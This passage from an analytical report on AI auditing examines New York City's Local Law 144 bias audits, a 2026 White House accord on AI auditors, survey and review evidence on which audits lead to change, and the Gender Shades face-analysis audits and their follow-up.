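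Disclosure has a mixed record in other fields. Miroslava Bavorova and co-authors found that food businesses in Berlin complied better with safety rules when inspection results had to be published. But Ho studied restaurant grades in ten American jurisdictions and found that the grades were inflated and inconsistent, and that grading took time inspectors could have spent on worse hazards. Disclosure can also be expensive. Listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the financial-reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was passed after the Enron scandal.

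A registry could reduce some of these drawbacks by withholding information. The PCAOB, for example, does not publish the defects it finds at an audit firm if the firm fixes them within 12 months. Raji and her co-authors also recommend repeat audits, because companies can promise improvements without making them. Outside testers needed several rounds to show that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had said they would not.

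Raji and her coauthors admit that their evidence is selective and incomplete, and that it mixes audits with government inspections. They also examine each choice separately, although the choices may interact. Access, for example, may help only if the auditor is independent. A legislature that adopted only one or two of the recommendations might therefore gain very little.

### New York City's Local Law 144

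New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

The audit the law requires is narrow. An auditor calculates how often a tool selects people from each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail. It also leaves out age and disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) links this omission to industry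 lobbying over the rules.

The median is a strange cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the published audit would not show that women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

Missing data can also hide a gap. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.9, above the four-fifths guideline. Suppose the tool also rejected 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants with missing data and found that many of the tools in published audits could fall below four-fifths.

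Employers largely choose what gets audited, because they decide whether a tool counts under the law. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched employers' websites and found just 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They coined "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law does not apply. Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. These came from about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. That share is very low for software that large employers use so widely, but it is not a compliance rate, since nobody knows how many of the 500 use a covered tool in New York.

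The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to build or distribute the tool, or who have a job with or a financial stake in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay for the audit. The law also gives auditors little help with access to data, and some told researchers that they had struggled to get what they needed. They also worried that the loose rules would let less scrupulous firms pick favourable data.

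Employers post audit summaries on their own websites rather than in a registry, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public collection kept by the city. Their six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking, so a job applicant with only a few hours would have little chance of comparing employers. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

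Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. The reviewers examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They also made test calls to check how complaints were handled, and most of the calls never reached the department. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

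The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), expects more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. That forecast is about the department's work in general, and better enforcement would not fix the law's design. An employer could comply fully with the law and still pick its own auditor, report a very low impact ratio and keep using the tool.

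### The White House accord

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, leaves even more to the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether each company's controls on its most advanced models are working, and that a committee of the company's board is to see that problems get fixed. Since the companies will hire these auditors, the assessments are third-party audits only in the looser sense, which allows the audited company to choose and pay its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and could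 profit from stricter requirements, but the objection closely matches the warning in *Outsider Oversight*. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord does leave room for firmer rules. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

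## What auditors check and which audits lead to change

Most AI audit reports stay private, so researchers have to ask auditors what they do. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues compiled a list of 438 people and 189 organisations that audit AI systems or do closely related work. They interviewed ten leaders in the field and sent a questionnaire to contacts at every organisation on the list. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit.

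Ninety of the respondents were in the United States, and only one auditor each replied from Africa, Asia and South America. The respondents answered before New York's and the EU's audit rules took effect, so their answers reflect a young, mostly Western profession with little regulation.

### What auditors say they check

Forty-six auditors answered a question about which parts of an AI system they assess.

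| What the auditor assesses | Share of auditors (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness on training or sample data | 78 |
| Quality of the training data | 78 |
| Real-world outcomes | 74 |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | 65 |
| Security, privacy and consent | 59 |
| Corporate environment and engineering process | 52 |
| Systems for reporting harm or appealing decisions | 52 |

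Auditors report testing data and results more often than examining how a company built the system. But the figure for real-world outcomes may be too high. Asked separately about harm incident reporting, 35 per cent of auditors said that they did not know about it or that it was not part of their audits. Another 30 per cent considered such reports but did not think them critical. It is hard to see how so many auditors could be studying real-world outcomes closely without these reports.

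Outsiders have little way to check what auditors say they do. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more. Only 7 per cent of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, so two auditors who both say they test for fairness may be doing quite different things.

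The questionnaire also asked directly whether bias audits should focus on disparate outcomes and treat a system's code and methodology as unimportant. Of all respondents, 74 per cent disagreed, but only 33 per cent of first-party auditors and 38 per cent of third-party auditors did. This difference could mean that people who do audits trust outcome tests far more than people who study them.

The groups are too small for that. The survey included 12 first-party and 11 third-party auditors, and some of the third-party group must have skipped the question, because three out of eight is the only fraction of 11 people or fewer that rounds to 38 per cent. If three more of those eight had disagreed, the figure would have been 75 per cent and the contrast with the full sample would have disappeared.

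### Why auditors' advice goes unheeded

Eighty per cent of auditors had recommended at least one change that the audited organisation did not make. This figure doesn't measure how much of their advice organisations ignored, but the auditors' other answers suggest that enforcement is a common problem. Of 43 auditors, 28 lacked a commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time and 23 lacked the power to require changes before launch, while 17 lacked access to the system's outputs.

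No first-party auditor reported lacking access to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 58 per cent of second-party auditors and 50 per cent of third-party auditors. These groups are also tiny, but a consultant may not get enough access even with a contract.

Many organisations avoid audits. Auditors ranked this reluctance and cost as their two biggest barriers. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit consultancy Parity, told the researchers that many corporate legal teams feel safer not knowing how far their models discriminate. An internal audit lead at a social media company described the same attitude, that if the company looked, it would find a problem and then have to fix it.

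Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. Require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. Notify people when they are subject to algorithmic decisions.
3. Require disclosure of key audit findings so that peers can review them.
4. Consider real-world harm in audits, and set up standard ways to report incidents and respond to them.
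5. Involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
6. Formalise the evaluation of auditors, and possibly accredit them.

Ninety-five per cent of respondents supported mandatory audits, although 53 per cent wanted them only for high-stakes systems. Most respondents were not auditors, who would gain business if the law required audits.

Accreditation was much less popular. It came near the bottom when respondents ranked 13 possible regulatory measures, and 75 people put it last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues kept it on their list because many auditors doubted the rigour of their peers, but warned that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. *Outsider Oversight* supports accreditation more firmly.

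### Which audits had an effect

The survey cannot show what successful auditors did differently. To find out, Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and selected work by journalists, civil-society groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. The academic studies include papers about auditing methods as well as audits of particular products and datasets.

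Much of the academic work only measured bias. Some form of "bias" appeared in 32.5 per cent of the abstracts of product, model and algorithm audits, while "accountability" appeared in 14 per cent. Word counts are a crude measure, but Birhane and colleagues also found that academic auditors rarely presented their findings with demands for specific changes.

Specific audits tended to have more effect. When an auditor names a company, says what it should change and explains how it should respond, the audit is harder to ignore, and campaigners can turn the findings into policy demands. Critics said ORCAA's audit of HireVue was too general to support any particular demand. But if an audit is too specific, the company may fix the one fault in the report and leave the wider problem alone.

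Whether an audit led to change depended heavily on the auditor's power over the audited organisation and relationship with the people affected. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, works with people harmed by automated systems and can take their cases to court. Birhane and colleagues credit it with helping to stop an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities. An academic with equally good evidence but no client cannot force a response this way.

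Effective auditors also put effort into finding harms and communicating results, the first and last of the four audit stages. The news organisations ProPublica and The Markup learned of problems through tips from the public, then published their findings for a wide audience. Their work contributed to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements.

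The timing of an audit and whether the auditor was internal or external mattered less than these factors. Internal auditors may fail to persuade their managers, and companies may ignore external ones.

These findings are plausible, but the review's method cannot establish them. Birhane and colleagues searched academic conferences fairly systematically but chose ProPublica and The Markup because they were prominent. Suppose academics and journalists each publish 100 audits, ten in each group lead to change, and the journalists' ten are also their most famous. A reviewer who reads all the academic audits but only those ten from journalists will conclude that journalism works far better. The review therefore gives no success rate for any kind of auditor. It also counts media coverage as an impact, even though a company can receive coverage without changing its product.

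### Regulators and the Clearview fine

The review's remark that regulators' audits tend to be procedural is based on two agencies. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examines documents, interviews staff, carries out some tests and gives an organisation one of four ratings for its compliance with data-protection rules. NIST tests face-recognition software and has no power to enforce its guidelines. The remark fits the ICO better than NIST, so it is weak evidence about regulators in general.

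Birhane and colleagues cite a £17 million fine against Clearview AI as evidence of the ICO's impact, but the fine was £7.5 million, imposed in May 2022, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A lower tribunal ruled that UK data-protection law did not cover Clearview's activities. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 but sent the case back without deciding whether the fine should stand, as the law firm RPC explains in *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Clearview then obtained permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 19 October 2026, according to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (2026).

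The review's other example, a £12.7 million fine against TikTok for misusing children's data, has held up better. Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* that TikTok lost an appeal against it in August 2026. Still, Birhane and colleagues do not trace either penalty to an ICO audit, so the fines mainly show that the regulator can punish companies.

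### Gender Shades and the follow-up test

One case has measurements from before and after the audit. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments, chosen so that women and darker-skinned people were much better represented than in earlier collections.

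The products were right 87.9 to 93.7 per cent of the time overall, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3 per cent of the people in the test, accounted for at least 61 per cent of each product's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs from some countries explained the gap by looking separately at the South African pictures, which had consistent lighting and poses. The products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

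Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 with their names removed, then published the results with the names included in February 2018. This gave the companies time to respond but not to prevent publication. Because several competitors were named together, each would look bad if only the others improved.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test on products from the three companies it had named, and added products from Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit.

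| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 (per cent) | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies narrowed the gap while also reducing their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but they had much the same weakness that *Gender Shades* had exposed in other companies' products.

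The audit probably prompted some of the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them deliberately, Amazon because police used its face recognition and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with *Gender Shades*. Kairos is therefore a poor example of a company that the audit did not affect.

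Error rates also depend on which results the tester counts. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, so both figures could be correct. A buyer would need to know how the product handles answers below that threshold. Raji and Buolamwini left out faces that the software failed to detect, so a product that often missed darker-skinned faces would not have scored worse for it.

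The test measured only how well the systems guessed gender from photographs of politicians. Nobody has shown from these results that the updates improved how any person was treated. Better performance on this task also does not guarantee better performance at identifying people, which NIST later tested.

The response to an outcome test can create new problems. IBM built *Diversity in Faces*, the dataset behind the reversed skin-tone figures in the SMACTR paper, to address the weaknesses that *Gender Shades* had found. It took the pictures from Flickr without asking the people in them whether they wanted to be in a face-recognition dataset. Repeating the accuracy test could show any resulting improvement, but checking for consent requires a process check.

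### How Raji weighs process against outcomes

None of these papers ranks one kind of evidence above the other, but Raji tends to emphasize the kind the auditor can get. SMACTR, which she and her co-authors designed for insiders, relies mostly on process checks. In *Actionable Auditing*, she and Buolamwini had only an ordinary customer's access, so they tested what the products did. The auditor survey and the 2024 review both recommend more attention to real-world harm, which neither complete documentation nor a test set can measure.

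In *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm*, a talk at the University of Chicago in March, Raji (2026) described AI auditing as a way to find out how deployed systems behave, what risks they pose and whether they meet their intended objectives. She argued that incident reports, workflow simulations and pilot experiments should supplement benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions or data on which developers compare models. She gave a talk with the same abstract at MIT in April.

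In the earlier example of a tool that screens warehouse applications, a benchmark would show how often the tool rejects qualified people in a test set. In a workflow simulation, recruiters could use its rankings of invented applications to show whether they correct its mistakes or accept them. An employer could then run a pilot at one warehouse and compare its hires with those at similar sites. After the full launch, incident reports might reveal problems nobody had thought to test for.

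Each method has weaknesses. A pilot exposes real applicants to a tool that may be unfair. Incident reports are little help in judging how common a problem is, because 12 complaints could come from 50 applicants or 50,000. People may not report problems at all. The audit lead at the social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the company already had a reporting system, and that having one "doesn't automatically solve the problem".

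Raji still supports process checks. In the same talks she called for clearer notions of engineering responsibility and for audit evidence useful in legal action. A test can show that a product failed, but a court may also want to know whether its developers took reasonable care, which requires records of their work.

Other critics object to what both internal and third-party audits leave out. An auditor who asks whether a system meets its intended objectives accepts those objectives, at least for the purpose of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged this in their own work, warning that people could still abuse face analysis after its error rates became more equal. A more accurate product might even be more useful for surveillance. Birhane and colleagues cite work by Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and Rumman Chowdhury, among others, showing how audits can encourage simplistic technical fixes.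 They add that some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance, may be impossible to audit and require moral or rights-based arguments.

Ecosystem audits, as Birhane and colleagues call them, are a partial answer because they extend beyond the model to the people and institutions around it. In one such study, Anna Brown and co-authors held workshops with families and front-line staff about the algorithms that child welfare services use. Participants in such workshops can ask whether an agency should score families at all, a question auditors don't have to consider if they only compare error rates.

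Testing from outside also has a more practical limit. Raji and Buolamwini could measure how much the three products had improved, but could not tell how the companies had improved them. IBM and Microsoft suggested that more diverse training data had helped, but outside testing could not separate the effect of new data from that of a new algorithm or training method, or show whether the next version would keep the improvement.
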